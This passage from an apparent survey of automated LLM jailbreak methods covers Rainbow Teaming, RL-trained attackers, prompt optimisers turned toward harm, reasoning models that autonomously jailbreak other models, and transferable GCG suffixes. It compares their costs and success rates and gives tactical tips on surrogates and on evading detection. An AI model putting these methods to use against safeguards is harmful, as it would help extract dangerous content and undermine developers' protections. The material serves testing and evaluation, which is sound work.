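*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the loop. The program picks a stored prompt and a cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. For example, it might turn a role-play prompt about cheese into a misspelled prompt about butter. A prompt that works in one cell often needs only small changes to work in another. The program discards rewrites that are too similar to the original and sends the rest to the target. A judge then compares the new reply with the reply to the cell's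 current prompt, and the program keeps the better prompt.

Each prompt is compared only with others in its cell, so a very successful role-play prompt cannot displace a weaker prompt of another type. The grid stores what the method has found so far. The search runs for as many rounds as the tester has set, even after a prompt succeeds.

Zhou and colleagues found that Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18% of HarmBench requests with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 60% for both PAIR and TAP. That comparison counts only successes on a fixed list of requests, so it doesn't measure the range of weaknesses found. The variety of Rainbow Teaming's attacks also depends on the categories the tester chooses, since a style of attack outside them may never appear.

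### Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

The attackers described so far learn only from the text in their context. A tester can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning, so that it stores what it learns in its weights. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target replies, and a judge's scores serve as rewards. Training then makes prompts that earn above-average rewards more likely. The REINFORCE method of Geisler and colleagues uses the same principle, but it changes a suffix instead of the attacker model.

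Training ends when the budget runs out or the rewards stop rising. The attacker can then write a prompt for a new request in one go. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes "investigator agents" of this kind. Some have only a billion parameters but can jailbreak much larger models.

The reward often adds other terms to the judge's score, such as penalties for changing the subject or using strange wording. Without these penalties, the attacker may learn to make easier requests or drift into gibberish. *ASTPrompter* (2024) trains its attacker on preferences between prompts to produce text to which a language model would assign high probability.

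A trained attacker can end up using a single pattern because repeating the most successful one earns the highest average reward. Suppose role-play succeeds 60% of the time and translation succeeds 50% of the time. Using each half the time earns an average reward of 0.55, but using only role-play earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the attacker to abandon translation, and the tester finds one weakness instead of two.

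The attacker can also settle on the worse pattern. If the first few role-play prompts fail by chance, training makes role-play less likely, and the attacker then has fewer opportunities to discover that it works better.

One remedy is to add a reward for spreading the attempts out. If the attacker uses pattern i with probability pᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ for it, training can maximise

Σ pᵢrᵢ − λ Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

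The second part, called an entropy bonus, is largest when all patterns are equally likely. The best probabilities are then proportional to e^(rᵢ/λ). With λ = 0.1, the attacker in the example uses role-play 73% of the time and translation 27%. With λ = 0.02, it uses role-play more than 99% of the time, so a small bonus adds little variety.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a prompt resembles earlier ones. Suppose the penalty is half the similarity to the closest earlier prompt. A role-play prompt with a judge's score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.45. A translation prompt with a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 ends up with 0.60, so training favours it.

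Both remedies depend on how the tester measures variety. If different wording counts as variety, the attacker can collect the bonus by paraphrasing a single idea. If the bonus is too large, the attacker may write original prompts that fail or don't address the behavior being tested. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) found similar trade-offs in *Jailbreak-Zero* between covering many risks, varying the meaning of the prompts and staying faithful to the safety policy under test. Their method can use an attacker as it is or train it further on a target's weaknesses. They report success rates of 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5.

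### Ordinary prompt optimisers

A tester may not need a specialised attack program. Developers already use software to improve the prompts in their own applications. DSPy, a popular toolkit for this, tries different instructions, scores the results with a measure the developer chooses, and revises the instructions.

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used prompt optimisers to maximise the danger of a model's answers instead of their quality. They took 150 harmful questions from two safety benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rate each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). Three of DSPy's optimisers then searched for a system prompt that would raise the average rating, starting from a one-line instruction to always answer the question.

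| Target model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SIMBA produced the highest score on every model, although it ran for at most four steps. Testing only with the starting prompt would have made Qwen 3 8B look almost as safe as Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

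These figures are average danger ratings, so 0.79 does not mean 79% of the attacks succeeded. The ratings may be too high, because the same judge guided the search and scored the outcome. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 ratings by hand and agreed with them. They do not describe a separate set of test questions, so the prompts may work less well on new questions.

The optimisers changed the system prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do. The results are therefore most relevant to open models and to services that let customers write their own system prompts.

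### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a hidden draft before they answer, can plan an attack over a whole conversation. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) tested this by having four reasoning models attack nine target models with 70 harmful requests, for a total of 2,520 conversations.

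A system prompt gave each attacker its goal and some general advice on persuasion. The attacker then opened with "Hi!" and had ten turns to get the target to comply, with no further human help. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up to the request gradually. The conversation also served as the attacker's memory, and the attacker did not have to stop at the first success. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

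The study's headline success rate is 97.14%. This means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top rating in at least one of 36 pairings of attacker and target. It says little about how often a single conversation succeeds. The results for each attacker, which count a request if any of the nine targets gave way, varied widely:

- **DeepSeek-R1** succeeded on 90% of requests.
- **Grok 3 Mini** succeeded on 87%.
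- **Gemini 2.5 Flash** succeeded on 71%.
- **Qwen3 235B** succeeded on 13%.

Success rates varied even more between targets. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of requests against DeepSeek-V3 and 61% against GPT-4o, but on only 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

When the researchers sent the requests directly, the average rating was below 0.6 for every target, so the conversations clearly made a difference. They also conclude that reasoning is essential, because DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, did poorly as an attacker. Only 4 of the 900 replies it obtained got the top rating. This evidence is weaker, since it comes from one model and ten requests. DeepSeek-V3 also had a higher average rating (0.89) than Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model (0.55). Reasoning therefore isn't enough to make a model a good attacker, and the study can't show how much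 it contributed to the other attackers' success.

Qwen3 235B failed mainly through its own mistakes. It often announced its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped on ethical grounds once it had succeeded, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. The attackers mostly used the techniques suggested to them, and a brief instruction to jailbreak the target, without such advice, did not appear to work.

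### Comparison with token search

Apart from AutoDAN, these methods need only the text that the target returns, so a tester can run them directly on a closed service. The methods also produce prompts that read naturally, which helps them pass filters that block improbable text. These filters usually measure perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. On Llama 2, GCG's prompts averaged a perplexity of 1,028 and AutoDAN's averaged 54. A perplexity filter stopped all of GCG's successful attacks on that model and none of AutoDAN's. But on GPT-3.5, the filter cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 17%.

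Natural-language attacks are not always stronger. Mehrotra and colleagues list a success rate of 54% for GCG on Llama 2, compared with 4% for TAP. They took the GCG figure from Chao and colleagues. In that group's main experiment, which used different requests and a different judge, GCG succeeded only 2% of the time. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a tester with white-box access has good reason to try both kinds of search.

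Counting only target calls leaves out the computation used by the attacker and judge. In the original TAP experiments on GPT-4o, TAP made 16 target calls and PAIR made 40. When Zhou and colleagues counted calls to every model involved, they got 683 for TAP and 27 for PAIR.

The results depend on how capable and compliant the attacking model is, as well as on the target. When Chao and colleagues tried three attackers in PAIR, the open models Mixtral and Vicuna succeeded on 88% and 78% of requests, but the larger GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 69%. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it was harder to get it to follow the required format.

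A tester should read some of the attacker's prompts and check that the attacker can break a model known to be weak before treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness. In the *Nature Communications* study, Qwen3 235B produced jailbreaks for 9 of the 70 requests when used as the attacker, while DeepSeek-R1 produced them for 63.

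## Reusing one string across requests and models

Most of the searches described so far produce text for one request on one target model and must be rerun for the next. A string that works more widely saves that effort. It is called universal if it works on many different requests, and transferable if it is found on one model and also works on another.

The two properties are easy to confuse because researchers have often found them together. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single, barely visible change that made an image classifier mislabel most photographs, and the same change also fooled other classifiers. But a string can have either property without the other. Suppose a tester searches on model A for suffixes that produce a forbidden limerick about cheese. The tester then tries each suffix on 49 other forbidden subjects,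 and on model B. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Suffix | Other subjects, model A | Cheese, model B | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 of 49 | fails | universal, not transferable |
| 2 | 1 of 49 | succeeds | transferable, not universal |
| 3 | 44 of 49 | succeeds | both |
| 4 | 0 of 49 | fails | neither |

Terms vary between papers. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call success on new requests "intra-model transfer" and success on a new model "inter-model transfer". Testers of deployed systems also use the term "universal jailbreak", which Davies uses to mean a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a real project would need. The recipe can be an ordinary written prompt.

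### Searching over several requests and models

Zou and colleagues extended GCG to universal suffixes by adding up losses. For a suffix s, requests x₁, x₂, … and models m, the search lowers

L(s) = Σᵢ Σₘ Lₘ(xᵢ + s)

where each term is the loss for an affirmative opening that fits that request. The rest of the GCG step stays the same, but the winning candidate may no longer be the best one for any particular request. In the toy search for "blue", "stone sky" had a loss of 1.6 and "lamp run" a loss of 3.5. If a second request, "name a paint", gives them losses of 4.5 and 2.0, the totals are 6.1 and 5.5, and the search keeps "lamp run".

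The search also adds up the gradients to make its shortlist. It first limits the length of each gradient to one, so that no single request dominates the sum. Adding gradients from several models works only if they share a vocabulary, because each gradient has one number per token. The finished suffix is just text, so the tester can try it on any model.

Zou and colleagues got better results by adding requests one at a time. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. With 25 requests on one model, a step takes 512 × 25 = 12,800 evaluations once all the requests are included, and 500 steps take at most 6.4 million. That maximum equals the evaluations for 25 separate GCG runs, so the shared suffix saves computation only when the tester uses it on further requests.

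In the original experiments, one suffix found on 25 requests succeeded on 98 of 100 new requests on Vicuna and 84 of 100 on Llama 2. Separate suffixes for each request had reached only 56% on Llama 2. The search for the shared suffix used far more computation than the search for each separate one, which may explain some of the difference.

Other experiments on the same version of Llama 2 had much lower success rates. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that multi-request GCG reached 19.5% with HarmBench's requests and classifier. The exponentiated-gradient method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* reached 7% on Llama 2 with one suffix for a whole set of requests, and no more than 26% on any of five open models. That method sums over all the requests from the start,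 which Zou and colleagues had found to work less well.

Chance also affects how universal a suffix is. Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times with different random seeds for each of 100 requests, on each of four open models. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on their original request but succeeded on others, so a tester should try every finished suffix on the whole set of requests before discarding it.

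### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues then tried their suffixes on closed models. They had found two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model family. The table gives success rates in percent on 388 new requests.

| What the target model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
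| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results are slightly higher for GPT-3.5 and much lower for GPT-4. The introduction's figures count a request as a success if at least one of several attacks worked on it, and no single string did as well. For PaLM 2, the researchers collected eight replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied.

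Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often could not interpret the long input and returned a request for clarification. Searching for longer could also reduce transfer. During the four-model search, success on the closed models rose at first, then fell while the loss on the open models kept improving. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffix may have overfit to peculiarities of the surrogate models. A tester can guard against this by saving suffixes from several points in the search and trying them all.

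### Later failures

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the searches with the same surrogate models and tested the suffixes on a wider range of open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate, so requests that a model would have answered anyway did not count. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

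All of these models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes transferred more easily to models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, although some of those models refused harmful requests without a suffix almost as reliably as the preference-optimised ones. Meade and colleagues also confirmed the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

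Direct searches on the preference-optimised models also had poor results. Suffixes found on Llama 2 13B raised that model's success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three had no effect after 24 hours of searching. A suffix that barely works on its own model has little effect to transfer, so the failure of these suffixes on other models is partly a failure of the search. Poor search results don't explain why suffixes that worked on Vicuna failed on Llama 2.

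There is only weak evidence that feedback from the target model helps. *Kov* (Moss, 2024) searched on Vicuna and used ten calls to GPT-3.5 to steer the search towards suffixes that worked on that model. It succeeded on all five requests tested, compared with four for GCG, but three of the five succeeded with no suffix at all. Both methods failed completely on a newer version of GPT-4 than the one Zou and colleagues had tested.

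Transfer can fail even between two versions of one model. *Snare* (2026) presents a defence against suffix searches that adapts models with LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute and adds a small set of new weights. Suffixes found on the original model largely stopped working on the adapted one. Routine updates may have a smaller effect than training meant for defence, but a tester still can't assume that a model with the same architecture is a good surrogate.

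### What makes a string transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that their choice of Vicuna as the surrogate explained much of the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. Claude 2's low figure might therefore reflect a poor surrogate as much as a robust model. The Claude chat interface also seemed to have an input filter, which may have lowered the figure further.

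They proposed to test this by distilling copies of other models, and began doing so. Suffixes found on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better, on average, than suffixes found on other surrogates. But that average covers several closed models, so it doesn't show whether transfer to Claude itself improved.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a fuller test on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. To measure how similarly two models represent text, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest internal activations in each model. The similarity score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. For example, if a prompt's three nearest neighbours were {tea, coffee, milk} in one model and {tea, coffee, juice} in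 the other, the models would share two of four neighbours, giving a score of 0.5.

The researchers then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer.

This correlation could have had another cause, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They trained a surrogate on the target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and, to preserve its safety training, on the surrogate's own refusals. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate then worked better on the target model in all three pairs tested, and so did new GCG suffixes. This is good evidence for the distillation conjecture, especially because the surrogate never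 saw the target's answer to a harmful request. But for two of the three pairs, the average score of the new GCG suffixes stayed below about 0.3 out of 1 even after distillation.

Ball and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation, using the refusal direction described earlier. They measured how far a request's activations point in that direction, and how far a suffix pushes them back:

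push = (activation without suffix) · v − (activation with suffix) · v

where v is the refusal direction. If a request scores 8 alone and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5. Suffixes with a larger push worked on more requests, and requests that scored lower to begin with were easier to break. If, as a simplification, a model refuses whenever the score is above 4, a push of 5 is enough for a request that starts at 8 but not for one that starts at 12.

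Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered much less, so a suffix found for a question about butter may work no better on one about margarine than on one about an unrelated subject. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama. Testers who can choose a surrogate model may therefore do better with a resistant one, if the search can break it, though this comparison covers only one pair of small models.

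### DeGCG: transferring a starting point

A string that fails on a new model can still be a good starting point for a search on that model. DeGCG, by Liu, Xie and colleagues, uses this by splitting GCG into two stages. The first stage searches for a suffix that makes a single opening token, such as "Sure", likely. The second starts from that suffix and lowers the loss for the full affirmative opening, on either the same model or a different one.

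The split exists because the first token is the hardest to change, and a search on the summed loss can make too little progress on it. A one-token target also doesn't mention the request, so the resulting suffix is less tied to any particular subject.

With 500 steps in total, DeGCG raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 19.5% to 29.6% when the first stage ran on Starling, and to 28.9% when it ran on Mistral. Running both stages on Llama 2 gave 39.0%, so most of the possible gain didn't need a second model. On Mistral, which was already easy to break, some transferred starting points did worse than ordinary GCG.

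The choice of starting string matters. When the researchers replaced the one-token suffix from Starling with an ordinary GCG suffix from the same model, the success rate on Llama 2 was only 12.6%, lower than with no transfer. DeGCG needs gradients from the target model in its second stage, so it reduces the computation needed for white-box tests but doesn't help an outsider testing a closed service.

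### Transfer to current models

Recent accounts suggest that transfer still happens but is less reliable than before. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that gibberish strings still work but that those found on open models transfer "a bit less well". He suggests that companies' training methods have diverged, which makes a good surrogate harder to find. Matt Fredrikson, one of GCG's creators, describes jailbreaks that carried over from small open models to frontier systems in *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop interview published on 24 September 2026. CyberScoop's summary includes no model names, dates or success rates, so he may have meant the 2023 work.

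The tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* give firmer evidence about written prompts. Gleave reports that hundreds of prompts from one shared pool were universal within at least one domain on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none was universal within any domain on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. So a prompt can be universal on one current model and fail to carry over to another, like suffix 1 in the table above.

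### What a tester may conclude

A failed transfer test is weak evidence of what a direct search on the target model would find. Meade and colleagues saw no transfer to Llama 2 7B, but Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a random search directly on that model and succeeded on all 50 of their requests. A transfer test may fail because the surrogate is too different from the target, because the suffix overfitted, or because the tester tried too few suffixes. If one suffix in ten transferred, a test of three would find none that did 73% of the time, and a tester would need 29 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Meade and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how many searches they ran and to test the results on many models.

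A successful transfer is much more informative, as long as the tester also sends the requests without the suffix. It shows that an attacker needs neither the target's weights nor a long series of calls to it. The attacker also pays for the search only once. If finding a suffix costs $500, that cost is the same whether the attacker uses it on one request or 1,000. If the suffix works on 40% of requests, 1,000 requests yield about 400 successes at $1.25 each, plus the price of the target calls.

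The search runs on an open model, so the provider's limits on repeated attempts offer little protection when a suffix works the first time. The provider can still block a string once it becomes known. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their suffixes before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working.

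## Measuring cost and comparing methods at equal budgets

An attack that transfers from an open model needs few calls to the target, but finding it takes a long search on the open model. Whether the attack counts as efficient depends on whether the tester includes that search. Two attacks can swap places in a ranking when the tester changes the size of the budget or the unit used to measure it.

### Units of cost

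A provider can see, limit and charge for target calls. Attacker calls, which are responses from the attacker model, run on the attacker's own hardware or account, so the target's provider never sees them. Money and time matter most to a real attacker, but prices change, and a faster chip shortens a search without making the target model any weaker. For GCG on Llama 2, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023) measured an average of 565 seconds per success in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, while a full run of 500 steps takes 77 minutes at the speed Zhao and colleagues measured. Both figures can be right for their own hardware and stopping rules.

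Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs, don't depend on the chip. For a model with N parameters that processes L tokens, the usual estimates are

forward pass ≈ 2 × N × L

backward pass ≈ 4 × N × L

A standard GCG step evaluates 512 candidates and computes one gradient, which together take as much computation as 515 forward passes. If the target model has 7 billion parameters and the request, suffix and target opening total 100 tokens, the step takes 515 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 720 trillion operations. An ordinary 250-token reply to a 100-token prompt takes about 5 trillion. A run of 500 steps therefore uses as much computation as about 74,000 replies, although it may end with a single call to the target.

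*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) describes an attack that switches off parts of the model to see what they do, and reports calls per success separately from FLOPs per success. The two measures can differ because the call count excludes these internal tests. Running many of the tests in one batch saves time but not computation.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring attacks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), because they cover gradients, attacker models and judges, and can be converted into energy or money once the hardware is known. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reaching a 50% success rate took an average of 23 trillion FLOPs per request with hand-written templates, 39 trillion with PAIR and 400 trillion with GCG. But each attack was limited to ten steps, and a standard GCG run has 500. The comparison therefore shows that GCG's first steps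 take a lot of computation, but not what a full search would achieve.

Measuring cost in FLOPs can also make a large model look more robust than it is. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation, and much of the increase would have occurred even if both models were equally easy to break.

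For closed models, the estimate fails because developers rarely publish N. A tester can still count calls.

### Eleven attacks with the same number of target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 calls to the target model per request. DeepInception, CipherChat and CodeAttack each used five to eight hand-written templates. Best-of-N sent randomly altered copies of the request. The other seven used an attacker model: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo, GPTFuzzer, Rainbow Teaming and ReNeLLM.

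The five main targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4o. The first round used 200 requests from HarmBench, and the second used 100 from JailbreakBench. All seven methods that use an attacker model used the same small one, Qwen2.5-7B. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged the replies, and the attack on each request stopped at the first reply the classifier marked as a success.

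Every reply from the target counted as a call, including refusals, blocked replies and replies during an attack's warm-up phase. A batch of eight replies counted as eight calls. For each budget B, He and colleagues reported the share of requests broken within B calls. They also reported the average number of calls per request, counting each unbroken request as the full 100.

The ranking of attacks changed with the budget. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls. The same reversal appears in the averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench, shown here for five of the attacks as the percentage of requests broken.

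| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 16.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 92.4 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 97.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| 50 | 98.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 47.8 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 |

A tester who allowed ten calls would conclude that TAP is a better attack than Best-of-N, while one who allowed 100 would conclude the opposite. PAIR ranks last of these five methods at one call, third at five calls, and last again from 30 calls onwards.

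Simple methods did surprisingly well. CodeAttack's eight templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of the HarmBench requests, more than any attacker-model method except ReNeLLM did with 100 calls. Best-of-N, which makes no attacker calls, reached 81.3%, second to ReNeLLM among the methods that could use the whole budget.

The settings may have put PAIR at a disadvantage. He and colleagues ran it as a search of up to 100 successive revisions, whereas its creators used 30 short conversations to avoid repetition. Comparing methods at the same number of calls is therefore not quite fair if one method's settings don't suit that budget.

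False alarms by the judge are another possible weakness. A second experiment partly checked for this by using GPT-4o as the judge and counting only the top score on a five-point scale. CodeAttack's success rates on the two gpt-oss models were 86% and 76% under this judge, compared with 89% and 82% under Llama Guard 4, so its high scores were mostly not an artefact of the first judge. The check is less reassuring for Best-of-N, because false alarms can accumulate over up to 100 replies per request.

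He and colleagues also resampled the requests 2,000 times. The overall shapes of the curves held up, but some methods' uncertainty ranges overlapped at individual budgets. A few single results also look unreliable. For example, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on none of the HarmBench requests against gpt-oss-120b but on 47% of those from JailbreakBench.

### ReNeLLM and its hidden cost

ReNeLLM (Ding et al., 2023) was by far the most successful method in the main comparison. It succeeded on 98.7% of the HarmBench requests, with an average of 3.9 calls to the target model.

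An attacker model first rewrites the request by applying one to six operations, such as paraphrasing or misspelling, in random order. A judge then checks whether the rewritten prompt is still harmful. If it is not, the method discards it and starts again from the original. If it is, the method places the prompt inside an ordinary task, such as filling in a table, and sends it to the target.

The target receives only prompts that have passed this check, so the count of target calls excludes the discarded ones. ReNeLLM needed a budget of only one target call to break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on the smaller Llama 3.1, but it made an average of 17.5 attacker calls per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and made an average of 7.1 attacker calls. He and colleagues did not include the checks on rewritten prompts in either count.

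Whether PAIR or ReNeLLM is cheaper depends on the price of a target call relative to an attacker call. PAIR makes about one attacker call per target call and averages roughly seven of each per request. If a target call costs p times as much as an attacker call, then PAIR costs about 7.1p + 7.1 per request and ReNeLLM costs p + 17.5, measured in units of the price of one attacker call. The two are equal when p is about 1.7, so ReNeLLM is cheaper against an expensive commercial model, and PAIR is cheaper against a target that costs no more to run than the attacker. An attacker worried about detection would choose ReNeLLM in either case because it makes fewer target calls.

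The check may be unnecessary. A related attack that He and colleagues built without it averaged 7.0 attacker calls per request. Adding the check raised this to 19.0 and lowered the success rate from 81.0% to 77.6%.

ReNeLLM's lead did not carry over to all newer models. With a budget of 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on 54% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 12% for TAP. But TAP did better on GPT-5, with 50% to ReNeLLM's 31%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 43% to ReNeLLM's 21%. Best-of-N reached at most 12% on any of the three models.

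### Target calls per success

A success rate and an average number of calls can be combined into one figure:

calls per success = average target calls per request / success rate

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) derives this by dividing total effort by total successes, so the number of requests cancels out. On GPT-4o, for example, Best-of-N averaged 64.2 calls per request over 200 requests, or 12,840 in all. It broke 109 of the requests, so it used about 118 calls per success.

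The same calculation for the other methods, using the HarmBench results of He and colleagues, gives the following figures.

| Method | GPT-4o: success rate | GPT-4o: calls per success | gpt-oss-120b: success rate | gpt-oss-120b: calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.5% | 4 | 97.0% | 7 |
| TAP | 85.0% | 32 | 22.5% | 381 |
| PAIR | 78.5% | 37 | 30.5% | 258 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 72.5% | 61 | 16.0% | 559 |
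| Rainbow Teaming | 63.0% | 100 | 0.0% | no successes |
| Best-of-N | 54.5% | 118 | 71.0% | 86 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 280 | 11.0% | 845 |
| GPTFuzzer | 15.0% | 587 | 15.5% | 572 |

TAP needs about a quarter as many calls per success as Best-of-N on GPT-4o, but more than four times as many on gpt-oss-120b. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language, which gives AutoDAN-Turbo little to learn from. This could also hinder TAP, since it too relies on the target's replies. Best-of-N ignores the content of refusals, so their uniformity doesn't make it less effective.

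CodeAttack is missing from the table because He and colleagues did not report its average number of calls. It makes at most eight calls per request, so it needs at most nine per success on GPT-4o and ten on gpt-oss-120b.

The average number of calls depends on when the tester gives up. Suppose an attack succeeds on the first call for half the requests and never succeeds for the other half. With a limit of ten calls per request, the average is 5.5 calls per request, or 11 per success. With a limit of 100, the average is 50.5 calls per request, or 101 per success. The attack, the model and the success rate are the same in both tests. A tester should therefore compare only figures measured with the same limit.

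The average also describes an attacker who doesn't care which requests succeed. Someone who wants an answer to one particular request may get it on the first call or never, and the average doesn't show which.

Cost per success becomes unstable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues trained a model to reason about how a conversation has developed before it answers, and divided the cost per success with this defence by the cost per success without it. The largest ratio was 122, against an attack called ICON. But the defended model failed on only two of the 120 requests in that test (1.7%). With three successes the ratio would have been about 80, and with one it would have doubled.

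### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues provide the most striking example of a ranking that depends on the test procedure. They used 50 requests to compare two attacks on Vicuna. DeepInception places the request inside nested layers of fiction, while the other, which they call rewriting, repeatedly rephrases it.

| Procedure | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one reply) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
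| Revised | 66% (five replies) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

The original procedure let the rewriting attack collect up to 25 replies to its prompts but gave DeepInception only one, and rewriting led by 32 percentage points. When the revised procedure allowed each attack five replies, DeepInception led by 50 points. With 50 requests, each success rate has a standard error of at most about 7 points, so chance in the selection of requests can't plausibly explain a swing of 82 points.

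The number of replies may explain only part of the reversal. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points and most of its replies, and each revision depends on what came before, so it also explored less varied prompts. DeepInception's success rate doubled with no change to its prompt, and the extra replies are the only explanation available from the experiment.

Even the revised procedure did not make the budgets equal. The rewriting attack used Vicuna itself to rephrase the prompts and check for refusals. Under the counting rule of He and colleagues, each of those responses would have counted as a target call.

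### A success rate with a penalty for steps

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, build the cost into the success rate. Each request receives the score

score = max(0, S − 0.2 × (K/N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of steps after the first, and N is the largest number the test allows. A success at the first step scores 1, one halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the very end scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the step-penalised success rate.

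The penalty can separate attacks with similar success rates. On the open model Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests and a single persuasive rewrite of the request succeeded on 61%. After the penalty, PAIR's score fell to 48%, while the single rewrite's score stayed at 61%.

But the penalty for late success is mild. An attack that breaks half of all requests at the last permitted step scores 40%, which beats an attack that breaks 39% of them immediately. Few attackers would prefer the slower attack if it took 250 steps.

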